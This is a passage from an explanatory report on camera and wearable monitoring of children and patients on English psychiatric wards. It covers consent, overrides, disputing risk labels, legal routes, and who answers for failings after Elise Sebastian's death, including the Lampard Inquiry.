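| Oxford Health | Bedrooms | Off until the patient consents | The team can override a patient who lacks capacity, in the patient's best interests |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | They do not always seek consent and have no standard process | The team discusses it, and the patient cannot opt out without its agreement |
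| South London and Maudsley, until 2022 | One seclusion room | Signs and meetings, without seeking consent | The patient could raise an objection |

South London and Maudsley also used the cameras throughout a unit where staff cared for one woman apart from other patients. The staff acted under the best-interests rules and did not seek her consent.

An opt-in system with the camera off by default protects a child best, because the camera stays off if staff forget to ask. But the wording has to be clear. Under the October 2023 procedure at North East London, staff should turn the camera on only "in response to identified and or with consent". A word such as "risk" seems to be missing after "identified", and "and or" could let a nurse turn the camera on without consent.

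Oxford Health's override in bedrooms applies only to patients who lack capacity, so it is narrower than East London's override in seclusion. In seclusion, Oxford Health proceeds without consent if medical staff find that the patient lacks capacity, the patient either refuses physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the clinical team agrees. Under those conditions, staff must at least give a reason specific to the patient.

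The inquiry's paper does not identify any of these wards as a children's ward. Oxford Health runs units for adolescents and has cameras in 25 of its 26 mental health wards, so some of those units probably have them. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reports that hospitals have installed the cameras in children's wards, and Elise Sebastian's ward in Essex was one. But a rule from an adult seclusion room does not necessarily show how staff ask a 14-year-old for permission to use a camera in her bedroom.

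In Essex the clinical team decides whether to turn off the camera in a room. According to EPUT's reply to an information request, a team that turns it off must document the decision, update the care plan and file an incident report. A busy team might well leave the camera on to avoid the paperwork.

According to the Prospect opinion column *Why I'm terrified of being spied on* (2025), some trusts have treated admission to the ward as implicit consent. This reasoning is weak for any patient and makes no sense for a detained one, who may not have agreed to be admitted.

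### A trust that changed its mind

North East London NHS Foundation Trust began piloting the cameras in one seclusion suite in June 2021, and by mid-2024 it had installed them in bedrooms on many of its wards. When the contract came up for renewal in 2025, managers asked an internal group to review the system. That July, the group recommended ending its use in all bedrooms, then phasing it out in seclusion rooms and in the suites where police bring people in a mental health crisis.

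The reviewers found too little evidence that the cameras achieved their purpose. They raised significant safety concerns and thought the cameras might harm the relationship between patients and staff. They also found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, even though the trust's procedure had called for opt-in consent since at least October 2023. A patient who depends on the ward team for leave, visits and discharge may agree to a camera because refusing seems risky.

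In January 2026 a second paper at the trust reversed half of the review's advice, recommending that the cameras stay in seclusion and crisis suites with stronger oversight. According to the inquiry's paper, they remain there, on by default. The trust had a practical reason, since staff need some way to check the pulse and breathing of patients who may be dangerous to approach. But these patients are also the least able to refuse, and the reviewers' doubts about the evidence apply to seclusion too. Police can bring a child in crisis to one of these suites if it accepts children, and the camera could already be on when the child arrives.

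NHS England's eight principles would rule out much of what these trusts did. Under them, a hospital should never apply the technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. For each patient, staff should record in writing why they are using it, what they told her, when they will review it and how she can withdraw consent, and give her a copy. If the evidence for a product is minimal, the hospital should run a trial with independent evaluation before using it more widely. In children's services, children should help choose and test the system wherever possible.

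The principles have less force than this suggests. NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental ill health, objects that the principles appeal to trusts to act lawfully and ethically but do not oblige them to. A February 2025 update to Rethink Mental Illness' *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) calls for trusts to pause the system until they can show that they follow the principles in practice. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025) is more favourable to the technology, but it also opposes blanket use and calls for safeguards to ensure consent "where appropriate". That wording leaves open whether consent is needed in the hardest cases, including those of most detained children.

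Better consent would not meet every objection. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that consent is not a "cure-all", because patients can only consent meaningfully to something that has a clinical justification. A hospital also has to understand the product before it can inform patients about it. After its pilot, Oxford Health wrote that the supplier needed to be more open, and at one point it stopped using the system until it had assurances about governance and security. If a patient had asked about security during that period, a nurse could not have given a reliable answer.

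### When monitoring gives a child more freedom

At home, monitoring can be part of a bargain that benefits the child. For *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 and analysed family posts from Chinese social media. One boy insisted on going out alone and shouted at his mother to stop following him, but he had little sense of traffic and tended to wander towards car parks. Once he wore a location watch, she could stay further back and still know roughly where he was.

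The researchers call this "monitored independence". The boy gained distance from his mother, while she could still find and contact him. She also limited the monitoring, so he wore the watch only for school and outings, and the family had no cameras in the bedroom or bathroom.

When another boy noticed a home camera pointing at him, he turned his back, covered the camera or demanded that his mother turn it off. She said he could not fully explain his objection but made it clear through his behaviour, and she sometimes turned the camera off. Ward staff who accept only spoken or written refusals would miss an objection like his.

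Resistance can also defeat the purpose of the monitoring, because a child who hates a device may not be wearing it when he needs it. The boy with the location watch once received several calls in a row from his mother, which made the watch vibrate. He didn't know how to answer. He hit the watch repeatedly and threw it onto the sofa, which cut off the location signal. His mother then stopped calling several times in a row.

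One mother went to see a film after her daughter fell asleep, and drove home when she got an alert that the girl had left the bedroom. The alert gave the mother more freedom, but it is less clear what her daughter gained. The study draws on accounts from five mothers and on public posts, and the researchers interviewed no children. It can therefore show how such bargains work, but not how common they are or whether children think they are fair.

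The Canadian report *Youth Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare*, which the digital literacy organisation MediaSmarts prepared with the McCradden Lab, draws on 28 interviews, a workshop and a survey of more than 300 people. The participants, all aged 10 to 17, were generally neutral or positive about AI in health care. But they wanted to know when clinicians use it, to have a real opportunity to refuse, and to have medical staff check its output and remain responsible for the final decision. They also worried about what would happen to their health data in the long term.

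These young people were considering AI in health care generally, which is easier to accept than a camera over the bed, so they would probably want at least as much say over the camera. A ward could offer a bargain like the one with the location watch. For example, a girl who accepts the camera could sleep without a nurse opening the door every fifteen minutes. She may prefer the nurse, and she is in a good position to judge which disturbs her more.

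### When staff should override a refusal

Staff should be able to override some refusals. A girl who refuses the camera because she intends to kill herself that night is not expressing a settled view about privacy, and staff have a duty to protect her life. Respecting her refusal might also lead to something she would like even less, such as an adult sitting in her room all night. The case for overriding a refusal can be stronger in seclusion. After staff sedate a boy, they have to know he is breathing properly, and opening the door might mean several adults holding him down. East London's trust adds that asking every patient in seclusion for permission could delay safety monitoring and increase distress.

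The maker argues that bedrooms without monitoring put patients at severe risk. It told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards. Like the maker's count of 1,774 incidents, these figures have no comparison group. But if even a few of those alerts prevented a death, requiring staff to accept every refusal would put lives at risk.

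But the camera can make some patients more ill. Sophie Alderman, who was 27 and deeply uncomfortable with cameras, killed herself in 2022 while a patient at an Essex hospital that used the system. LBC reports that her mother believes it contributed to her paranoia and says there is no clear record that Sophie understood or consented to it. The maker's head of patient safety has accepted that the system may not suit everyone and that filming someone for 24 hours a day could be a very significant invasion of privacy. Prospect quotes a former patient who avoided the camera by sleeping under a desk, where staff would also have found it harder to see her.

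Loss of trust in staff is a safety problem as well as a personal one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a girl tells a nurse before she harms herself on six occasions in ten. A camera that lets staff reach her in time on a quarter of the other occasions would raise the total to seven in ten. But the girl may stop confiding in people who keep the camera on against her will. If d is the share of occasions on which she tells someone and c is the share of the rest that the camera catches, staff reach her in time on this share of occasions:

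d + c(1 − d)

If c is 25%, the total falls below the original 60% when d is below about 47%. The camera would then make her less safe even though all its alerts in these cases were correct, and a manager who counted only alerts would record a success.

An override is therefore easiest to justify when the danger is specific and immediate, the child cannot make the decision, and the camera can do something a visit cannot. Xiang and colleagues suggest that overrides at home should be limited, visible and reviewable, and the same approach suits a ward. Staff could turn the camera on for one night, tell the girl why, and have a senior clinician from outside the shift decide the next day whether to continue. If a competent girl refuses a camera in an ordinary bedroom, staff should visit her more often. This takes staff time, but a ward that plans its staffing as if it had no camera already has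 most of that time.

The child should also be able to see whether the camera is covered. IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* (2026) describes a Dutch hospital where heart patients can pull a cord to cover the cameras during personal care or visits. A cord would be dangerous on a psychiatric ward because a patient could use it as a ligature, but a sliding shutter might work instead. Wards also need a record of who opens the images. The BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that a director of the Essex trust acknowledged at the Lampard Inquiry that staff could misuse the system.

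### What a family can dispute

Permission given at the start does not help a child whom the system later misclassifies. Suppose a 14-year-old boy detained on a psychiatric ward wears the illustrative outburst wristband from the earlier sections. Every Friday the software adds up the week's alerts and labels anyone with more than 220 "high risk of aggression". The boy has 240. His responsible clinician, the senior professional in charge of his treatment, cancels his Saturday visit home, and his father objects.

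A family member who challenges the system could be objecting to the data, the software's inference from them, the clinician's decision or the monitoring itself. Each objection needs different evidence and a different person to resolve it.

| What the father disputes | An example | Who can correct it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Another boy wore the wristband on Tuesday | Ward staff, with the maker if it holds the recordings | Sensor log and record of who had which wristband |
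| The inference | Basketball caused many of the alerts | The maker can change the rule; the clinician can set the label aside | Times of alerts, incident notes, test results for boys his age |
| The decision | He has never hurt anyone on a visit home | The responsible clinician | Notes from earlier visits and the staff's own risk assessment |
| The monitoring | He should not be wearing the wristband at all | The boy if he is competent, otherwise his parents or the clinical team, depending on the legal basis | Benefits so far, his distress and the alternatives |

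A family may win on one point without settling the others. Even if the maker corrects Tuesday's data, the total might still be over 220. The clinician could ignore the label but still cancel the visit for another reason. If she restores the visit but the wristband stays on under the same rule, the family may have the same argument next Friday.

### One dispute from start to finish

The father objects on Friday evening. The nurse in charge cannot change the label, but she can record his objection, ask the maker to preserve the week's data, and mark the label as disputed so that weekend staff do not treat it as fact. She should also ask the boy, away from his father, what he thinks happened and whether he wants to go home.

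The decision about Saturday's birthday visit cannot wait for a full investigation, because a later apology would not make up for missing it. Under the Mental Health Act, the responsible clinician, or whoever is covering for her, decides whether to grant leave. In this example, the boy has made five visits home without trouble, and staff recorded one outburst during the week, when he kicked a door. The clinician could allow a two-hour outing with his father and a nurse, which would protect other people if the label is right and let the boy keep part of the day if it is wrong.

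On Monday, ward staff examine the log. The boy wore the wristband for 50 hours, or 1,000 three-minute windows. He played basketball during 100 of these windows, which produced 70 alerts. The other 900 produced 170 alerts, a rate of about 19%. At that rate, all 1,000 windows would have produced about 189 alerts, and the software would not have labelled him high risk.

The log also exposes a more general fault. With the wristband's sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the expected number of alerts in 1,000 windows at a base rate π is:

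1,000 × [0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)] = 200 + 600π

A boy with no outbursts would get about 200 alerts, and a boy with the 5% base rate from the earlier example would get about 230. A few games of basketball change the total by more than that difference of about 30. The label is therefore a poor guide for every child on the ward, and the clinician should stop using it for decisions about leave until the maker has shown that it works.

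She then reconsiders his leave without the label. One kicked door and five peaceful visits give her little reason to keep him in. If staff had instead recorded three fights that week, she could reasonably restrict his leave, but she should give the fights as her reason. Either way, the hospital should have to justify the restriction, because the boy can't prove that he won't be aggressive next Saturday.

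She should give her decision and reasons in writing, and staff should add the outcome beside the old label in his notes. Otherwise, staff at another hospital might read "high risk of aggression" a year later without learning that his own clinician had rejected it. If she keeps the restriction and the father still disagrees, he can ask for a second opinion or complain to the trust. The boy can also apply to the mental health tribunal, which mainly decides whether his detention should continue. It can recommend leave but cannot order it.

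### What stops families from objecting

The father needed the log, but families may struggle to get one. Under data protection law, a hospital normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, or longer if the request is complex. By then, any clear camera footage may have been deleted. Families should ask the hospital to preserve the data on the day they object, and make the formal request later. A ward could save everyone time by printing the week's alerts for any child whose leave depends on them.

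Parents may also fear that staff will think them uncooperative. This father depends on the same clinician for next week's visit, and his son will spend the weekend with the nurses whose judgement he is questioning. An advocate from outside the hospital can raise the objection on parents' behalf, and detained patients in England have a right to one. Managers can treat objections as reports of possible faults and check that families who object don't lose visits.

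Parents and children do not always want the same thing. The boy might be relieved that he isn't going home but afraid to tell his father. In a case about an adult, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *East London NHS Foundation Trust (25 009 499a)* (2026) records a refusal to consider a mother's complaint about her daughter's capacity assessment, because the daughter did not want it. Under NHS complaint rules, a hospital must not consider a complaint that someone else makes for a child unless there are reasonable grounds for the child not making it personally.

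Families may want more monitoring as well as less. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)*, a father complained that a council had removed a camera he had put in his son's room at a care home. He said that without it he could not check his son's care or counter false records. The falsified observations in Essex make his reasons easy to understand. But the camera also films his son, who may have his own view of it.

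Staff usually can't change the system's output. A nurse who knows that basketball caused the alerts may have to leave "high risk" on the screen because the maker controls the rule that produces the label. Before buying a system, a hospital should make sure staff can annotate a label, hide it during a dispute and switch off one child's predictions without switching off everyone's. The contract should also set a deadline for the maker to answer a reported error.

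### Legal routes

Data protection law gives the family several options, and the boy can use them himself if he understands them. He can ask for a copy of his data and for errors to be corrected. Correction works well for Tuesday's readings, which came from the wrong child, but less well for "high risk of aggression", which a hospital could defend as an accurately recorded opinion. In that case, he can ask the hospital to add his own statement.

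He can ask the hospital to restrict the use of disputed data while it checks whether they are accurate. This is the closest the law comes to the interim protection in the example, although the hospital may still use the data to protect another person's rights. NHS trusts usually rely on their public duties rather than consent as the legal basis for handling patients' data. Where they do, a patient can object to the processing because of his particular situation, and the trust must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

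Article 22 of the EU's GDPR lets people contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing and have a person intervene. A recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so a family can cite this one in a challenge, but it does not ban such decisions outright.

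In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but keep tight limits on significant ones that use health data. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it.

As under the EU rule, the boy's claim would be strongest if the clinician had simply followed the software, for example by cancelling leave for everyone with a red label. His father would need the notes to show how she decided.

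Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has a wider scope because it gives any child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting the child. Adults must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The article therefore applies to the camera and the cancelled visit whether or not software made the decision. In official proceedings, the child can speak directly or through a representative. The UK has ratified the convention, but Parliament has not made it directly enforceable in English courts, so a family would normally cite it in support of another claim.

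A complaint about care goes first to the trust and then, if its answer is unsatisfactory, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. In April 2026 the ombudsman partly upheld a complaint about Oxevision against the Essex trust, from a patient known as Miss B. According to Williamson, the trust had failed to seek her consent, give her adequate information, turn the camera off when she asked and keep sufficient records of how staff used it.

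In *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*, Woodward says staff came in while she was showering and asked her to hurry because they were getting so many alerts. She says they also contradicted one another about whether the camera recorded her and how long any film was kept. The ombudsman found that the lack of transparency had worsened her anxiety and undermined her trust. The NHS trust apologised, said it was changing how it asks for consent, and had to pay her £925.

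The ruling helps families because it counts a failure to ask and explain as an injustice in itself, so they don't have to prove that the camera caused a physical injury. It does not make bedroom cameras unlawful. In an earlier complaint about a radiotherapy room, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that using a camera was justified but criticised the hospital for not giving patients clear information. That hospital had at least turned the camera off when the patient objected, and staff used an intercom.

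The ombudsman process is also slow for a child. Miss B entered the ward in October 2021, four and a half years before the ruling. Some of that time may have passed before she complained, but a 14-year-old who waited that long would be an adult by the time of the ruling. The ombudsman's recommendations are not legally binding, although trusts usually follow them.

Complaints about data handling go to the Information Commission, known until 30 September 2026 as the Information Commissioner's Office. The 2025 Act requires organisations to have a procedure for such complaints and to acknowledge each one within 30 days, so a family should normally try the hospital first. Under its old name, the regulator opened an investigation into the maker of Oxevision after campaigners questioned how it collects, keeps and uses patients' data. The regulator can fine an organisation and order it to change how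 it handles data, but it cannot grant a boy his Saturday visit, so his father still has to persuade the responsible clinician to allow it.

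## Establishing who answers when a child is harmed

Complaints and data requests can change how a hospital treats a child who is still on the ward. After a death or serious injury, a family needs to know what caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who is to blame and who pays.

What caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who is to blame and who must pay are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose an overnight software update makes a boy's seizure band less sensitive. He has a seizure in hospital, the band sends no alert, and the delay in treating him causes brain damage. The update caused the missed alert, but the maker had a duty to test it, and the hospital had a duty to ask whether updates could change the alerts. An engineer who skipped the tests would be to blame. If the engineers tested carefully and still missed the fault, perhaps nobody is to blame,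 but the maker might still have to pay, because liability for defective products does not depend on carelessness. An insurer can also settle the claim without explaining anything to the boy's parents, so payment alone does not provide accountability.

### Why nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He thought it fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. An engineer who writes every rule in an alarm can do that, but a model trained on data follows patterns that no engineer wrote, and some models keep changing after sale. The maker and the user may therefore both be unable to predict a particular error. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional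 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

But a maker can know how often its product fails without knowing when it will fail. The maker of the illustrative wristband knows that the device misses one outburst in five, and chooses whether to sell it to wards that might then check on children less often. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for such machines. There may still be nobody to blame if everyone took reasonable care and a rare error hurt a child. Even then, the hospital can have a duty to explain what happened, and the law can require somebody to pay compensation.

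Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish someone who could not have known, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets every individual off. He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. On this approach, five managers who all ignore a broken alarm can each be fully to blame.

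Thompson's test works less well when harm comes from decisions that were each reasonable. Five managers might each remove one hour of staff time from a ward, without knowing about the others' cuts, and together leave it unsafe. The organisation itself then has to answer for the harm, and somebody should have had the job of watching the total. Shared duties also failed in an unrelated case, the fatal attack on children in Southport in 2024. Responding to an inquiry into the attack, the Home Secretary told Parliament that no agency had taken charge of the risk the attacker posed, so the failure "belonged to everyone, belonged to no-one" (Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026)).

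In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. On a ward, the nearest operator is often a temporary worker using a tablet.

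However, the nearest worker is sometimes at fault. Someone who records checks that never took place deceives colleagues who rely on the record. They are less to blame if their workload was impossible, but they are still at fault. Elish describes a common pattern of misplaced blame, but that pattern isn't enough to decide what a particular worker deserves.

An objection to all three accounts is that most gaps in responsibility are duties that someone could have assigned but nobody did. If no one on a shift has the job of answering alerts, the manager can assign it. This seems right for most of what goes wrong with monitoring systems, provided that whoever gets the duty can carry it out.

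### The five years after Elise Sebastian's death

Several bodies have examined Elise Sebastian's care since she died in April 2021. The Essex trust investigated first, but Hayes, in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, found that it missed the false entries in Elise's observation record, although timings from the camera were available. The false entries emerged at the inquest, which ended in May 2025 when the jury found that neglect had contributed to her death. Elise's mother, Victoria, told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that the inquest hearing had lasted almost a month.

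An inquest establishes who died, and how, when and where. The jury's finding was an official account of what caused Elise's death, but the law forbids an inquest to decide whether a named person is guilty of a crime or whether anyone owes compensation.

A coroner who believes a risk of further deaths remains must report it to someone with the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do and when, or to explain why it will do nothing. The coroner cannot order any change or inspect the ward later. Hayes signed her report on 8 February 2026, more than eight months after the inquest. She addressed it only to the trust's chief executive and copied in the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The maker therefore had no duty to reply, even though her concerns included the disputed question of whether staff could mute the alert.

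The trust (EPUT, 2026) replied on 2 April, nearly five years after Elise died on 19 April 2021. It reported adding a nurse and a healthcare assistant to each shift in 2021. It also reported that patients on the children's wards who need frequent or constant observation now need permission from the nurse in charge to go to their bedrooms. This directly addresses one of the two main causes the jury identified. The trust accepted that the entries were false and that leaving Elise alone was a serious failure.

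The trust's other answers were much weaker. To explain how its investigation missed the false entries, it wrote that its investigators are staff from elsewhere in the organisation who work with the information available at the time. It proposed more detailed checklists but did not mention the camera timings. On discipline, it described its procedures and said that staff could be referred to their professional regulators, but did not say whether it had used those procedures or referred anyone in this case. It also did not explain why the board that ran the camera trial never asked about the missing reports of Wi-Fi faults.

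The trust disputed one concern as factually incorrect. Hayes had written that another inquest found false observation records for a patient at Elise's unit who died on 12 July 2022. The trust replied that the patient had been at a different unit. Morgan-Rose Hart died on that date, and her ward was in Harlow, so the trust appears to be right about the place. But staff at the same trust had falsified records again 15 months later, and the correction does not explain why nobody had investigated or monitored this after the first death, which is what Hayes wanted to know. The trust only referred her to its general work on observations.

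### What the maker and the regulators answer for

The maker sets firm limits on its own responsibility. Laura Couzens, its head of patient safety, told Channel 4 News that organisations and clinicians are best placed to decide how to use the technology in clinical practice. She added that the company supports explicit consent.

This is a reasonable position on staffing, since a camera company cannot write a hospital's rota. It is weaker on anything the company controls, such as the threshold for an alert, the range of breathing rates the camera can report, what a tablet displays when it loses its connection, and whether one button can silence an alarm. UK rules also require the maker of a medical device to state its purpose, supply instructions for using it, and monitor how it performs after sale. Replacing the "mute" button with a "reset" that repeats every three minutes was a product change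 that affected what staff do.

The regulators divide responsibility in a similar way. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can require a maker to correct or withdraw an unsafe device. The CQC can restrict a hospital's services or prosecute it for unsafe care, and after Elise's death it used urgent powers that led the trust to draw up an action plan. The courts can also punish a trust for unsafe premises. Garden Court North Chambers' *Lampard Inquiry hears two weeks of evidence from bereaved families and friends* (2026) notes that EPUT faced prosecution in 2021 over safety failings involving ligature points. But using a camera on a ward can still be unsafe even if the camera meets its specification and the ward passes inspection.

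A House of Lords committee has recommended giving the MHRA more powers over AI used as a medical device (Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure*). That could improve the device, but would not by itself close the gap between the regulators. A joint inspection of the first few wards to use a new system would address that gap more directly.

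### Who has answered for each failing

The table sets out who had each duty in Elise's case and who has publicly answered for it.

| Failing | Who had the duty | Who has answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| One worker had about 66 observations an hour to do | Trust managers, who knew staffing was too low | The trust, which added staff; no named manager |
| Staff made false entries | The staff who made them | The trust, which accepted the fact; whether it disciplined anyone is not public |
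| Elise entered her bedroom alone | Medical staff, who set observation levels, and ward staff, who carried them out | The trust, which changed the rule on access |
| Nobody watched the office monitor while the Wi-Fi was faulty | Ward staff, with the project board overseeing them | The trust, for the Wi-Fi but not for the board's oversight |
| Staff may have been able to silence the alert | The maker for the design, the trust for its use | The trust, in its reply; the maker has given evidence about the system to the Lampard Inquiry |
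| The investigation missed the false entries | The investigators and the senior managers who approved their work | The trust, in part |
| No outside body clearly had to check the camera and the ward together | Unclear, because the MHRA covers devices and the CQC covers care | Nobody |

People either knew about the staffing, the Wi-Fi and the missing reports or could have found out by asking. Matthias's responsibility gap explains none of these failings, because Hayes did not find that the software had learned something its makers could not have predicted.

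The problem of many hands fits much better, since staff, managers, the project board, the investigators and the maker all had some part in what happened. But nearly every duty belonged to somebody, so in principle one could trace who was responsible. Instead, the trust has answered for almost everything as a single body, which is the collective solution that Thompson rejected. Elise's family can read what the trust did wrong, but not which manager decided that an impossible workload could continue.

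There is also some sign of a moral crumple zone. The trust mentioned disciplinary procedures when discussing the false entries, but not when discussing the managers who knew about the low staffing. It also wrote that missed observations are "often down to human error", a poor explanation on a ward whose schedule required a check every 55 seconds. The jury, however, listed low staffing alongside the false records, so the official finding did not put all the blame on the nearest worker.

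The last row shows the clearest case of a duty that nobody held, and a government could assign that duty to someone. In the other cases, a family mostly needs a way to make the person who held the duty explain what they did.

### The Lampard Inquiry

The Lampard Inquiry can compel people to give evidence, which a coroner's report cannot do. Like an inquest, it cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. Its main power over the future use of the cameras is to recommend changes, which it can do before its final report.

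The inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, responded to the December 2025 request to suspend the cameras in Essex bedrooms. She said she would seek more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought it appropriate and necessary. After the July 2026 hearings, the inquiry devoted its October session to an "Interim Recommendations Hearing" on observations, technology and resuscitation, which began in Chelmsford on 5 October (Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026)). It let the health department and NHS England discuss the evidence with each other beforehand so that they could prepare for any recommendations.

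According to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026), the chair said she would act on issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". That standard does not require proof that the cameras have caused deaths. She also said the evidence would be relevant to mental health units across the country.

On 20 October, Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked the Essex deaths inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision throughout England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visits. Brenda Campbell KC, who represents other families, asked for the system to be removed from bedrooms and wards. The hearing was told that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years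 while the system was monitoring them. Like the maker's counts of incidents, that number has no comparison group.

There has since been no report of an interim recommendation on the cameras, although the inquiry could have made one without press coverage. The final report, according to BBC's *Outcome of Lampard Inquiry delayed by six months*, is not due until mid-2028, about seven years after Elise died.

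A recommendation would not bind anyone. In a briefing commissioned by the inquiry, Ireton explains that public bodies do not have to respond formally. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* reports that 54 inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, and that bodies often accept them in principle but carry them out only in part. The Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after the conviction of the neonatal nurse Lucy Letby, reviewed three decades of NHS inquiries and found that most of their recommendations had not led to action (Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*). Baroness Lampard could reduce the risk of inaction by naming who should act on each recommendation and asking for a public reply by a fixed date.

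One patient's complaint changed the Essex trust's policy sooner than the inquest or the inquiry did. After the ombudsman ruled on Miss B's complaint, a rapid review identified two options: pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. The trust chose to continue but now leaves the camera off unless the patient gives informed consent, as Stop Oxevision reports from the board's minutes.

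### How logs help and mislead

In Elise's case, the camera timings contradicted a record that had looked complete. A good log records when a patient entered a room, when the system sent an alert and when somebody responded. It can also protect staff. If a nurse reached the door within a minute of an alert, the log may be her best defence against a claim that she ignored it.

A log covers only what the equipment detected. The times recorded for Elise's arrival in her bedroom contradict the entry that placed her in a communal area at 18:20, but the bedroom camera alone could not show whether anyone had checked on her in the lounge at 17:40, when the bedroom was empty. Clocks can also disagree. If the ward's clock had been two minutes fast, an honest entry at 18:10 could appear to conflict with the camera, although no plausible error would explain the 18:20 entry.

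A log entry that reads "alert sent" does not prove that anyone heard the alert, because the volume may have been down or the tablet offline. If staff share passes, an entry that reads "alert reset" does not identify who reset it. The software may also have changed since the incident, so running the recording through it again could produce a different alert. At 20 alerts an hour, staff would get 160 in an eight-hour night, but an investigator who already knows which one preceded a death may think it should have stood out.

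Courts can trust computers too readily as well. English criminal courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office used evidence from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. A nurse accused from a log should therefore be able to see the software's version and fault reports as well as the entries about her.

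NSUN reports that the maker first conceded in October 2025 that its system makes recordings. Families who don't know the recordings exist can't ask for them as evidence, and by the time they think of asking, the clear footage may be gone.

The hospital needs the logs for its daily checks and its investigation, but neither it nor the maker should be the only holder, because either may be to blame. It would be better for the hospital to keep the log of alerts and responses and, after any death or serious injury, for a copy, including film, to go immediately to someone independent of both. For a death, that could be the coroner. Each night the system could also send the independent holder a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. The hash contains no images, so it would not compromise the children's privacy.

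Corrections to care records need the same protection. The trust told Hayes that when its auditors find gaps in observation records, they meet the staff member and the gaps are "completed". If that means adding a missing check later, the record should show when it was added. Otherwise, a misleading entry could replace an honest gap.

A review of English nurseries found compelling evidence that footage helps in prosecutions, but not enough evidence to require cameras in every nursery, and the government is running a pilot (Department for Education's *New CCTV pilot and guidance to keep children safe in nurseries*). A psychiatric ward that wants to keep cameras to provide evidence should make that case openly, because it is different from claiming that cameras prevent harm.

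### Who pays under English law

A family that sues a hospital for negligence must show that the hospital owed the child a duty of care, that its care fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the injury. The duty is rarely in doubt for a child on a ward. For clinical decisions, the court asks whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, and whether their view is logically defensible. If the care plan required a visit and staff missed it, the fact that the AI monitor showed no problem would be a poor defence.

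The trust normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence through a scheme run by NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS. The trust can also be negligent as an organisation, for example by assigning one person 66 checks an hour. Using agency workers is unlikely to free it from liability. In a 2013 case against Essex County Council about a pupil injured in a swimming lesson, the Supreme Court held that bodies responsible for vulnerable people, such as children and patients, can remain liable when they delegate that care to contractors.

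Causation is often the hardest part, because the family must show that the child would probably have avoided the injury if the hospital or maker had done its job. Suppose a camera that was working properly would have detected a crisis 80% of the time, and staff would have arrived in time after half of those alerts:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A claim against the maker of a failed camera would be hard to win, because a working camera would have saved the child only 40% of the time. English law does not usually award 40% of the damages for losing a 40% chance of avoiding an injury. A court would look at the evidence about that night rather than rely on averages, but the calculation shows why a serious fault does not guarantee compensation. A hospital could not so easily argue that the child would probably have been harmed anyway, because the slow response would be its own.

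Compensation for a child's death can be very small. For a death in 2021, the fixed bereavement award was £15,120, and parents could claim it only if the child was under 18. Morgan-Rose Hart had just turned 18, so her mother could not have claimed it. Families can also bring a human rights claim if a hospital failed to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk of suicide. This can produce an official finding of failure even when the damages are modest.

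The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The family still has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury, and the producer can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A bedroom camera supplied with its software is clearly a product, but software supplied separately, such as an app that a parent downloads to analyse video from an existing camera, may not be. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, has taken on a review of this law.

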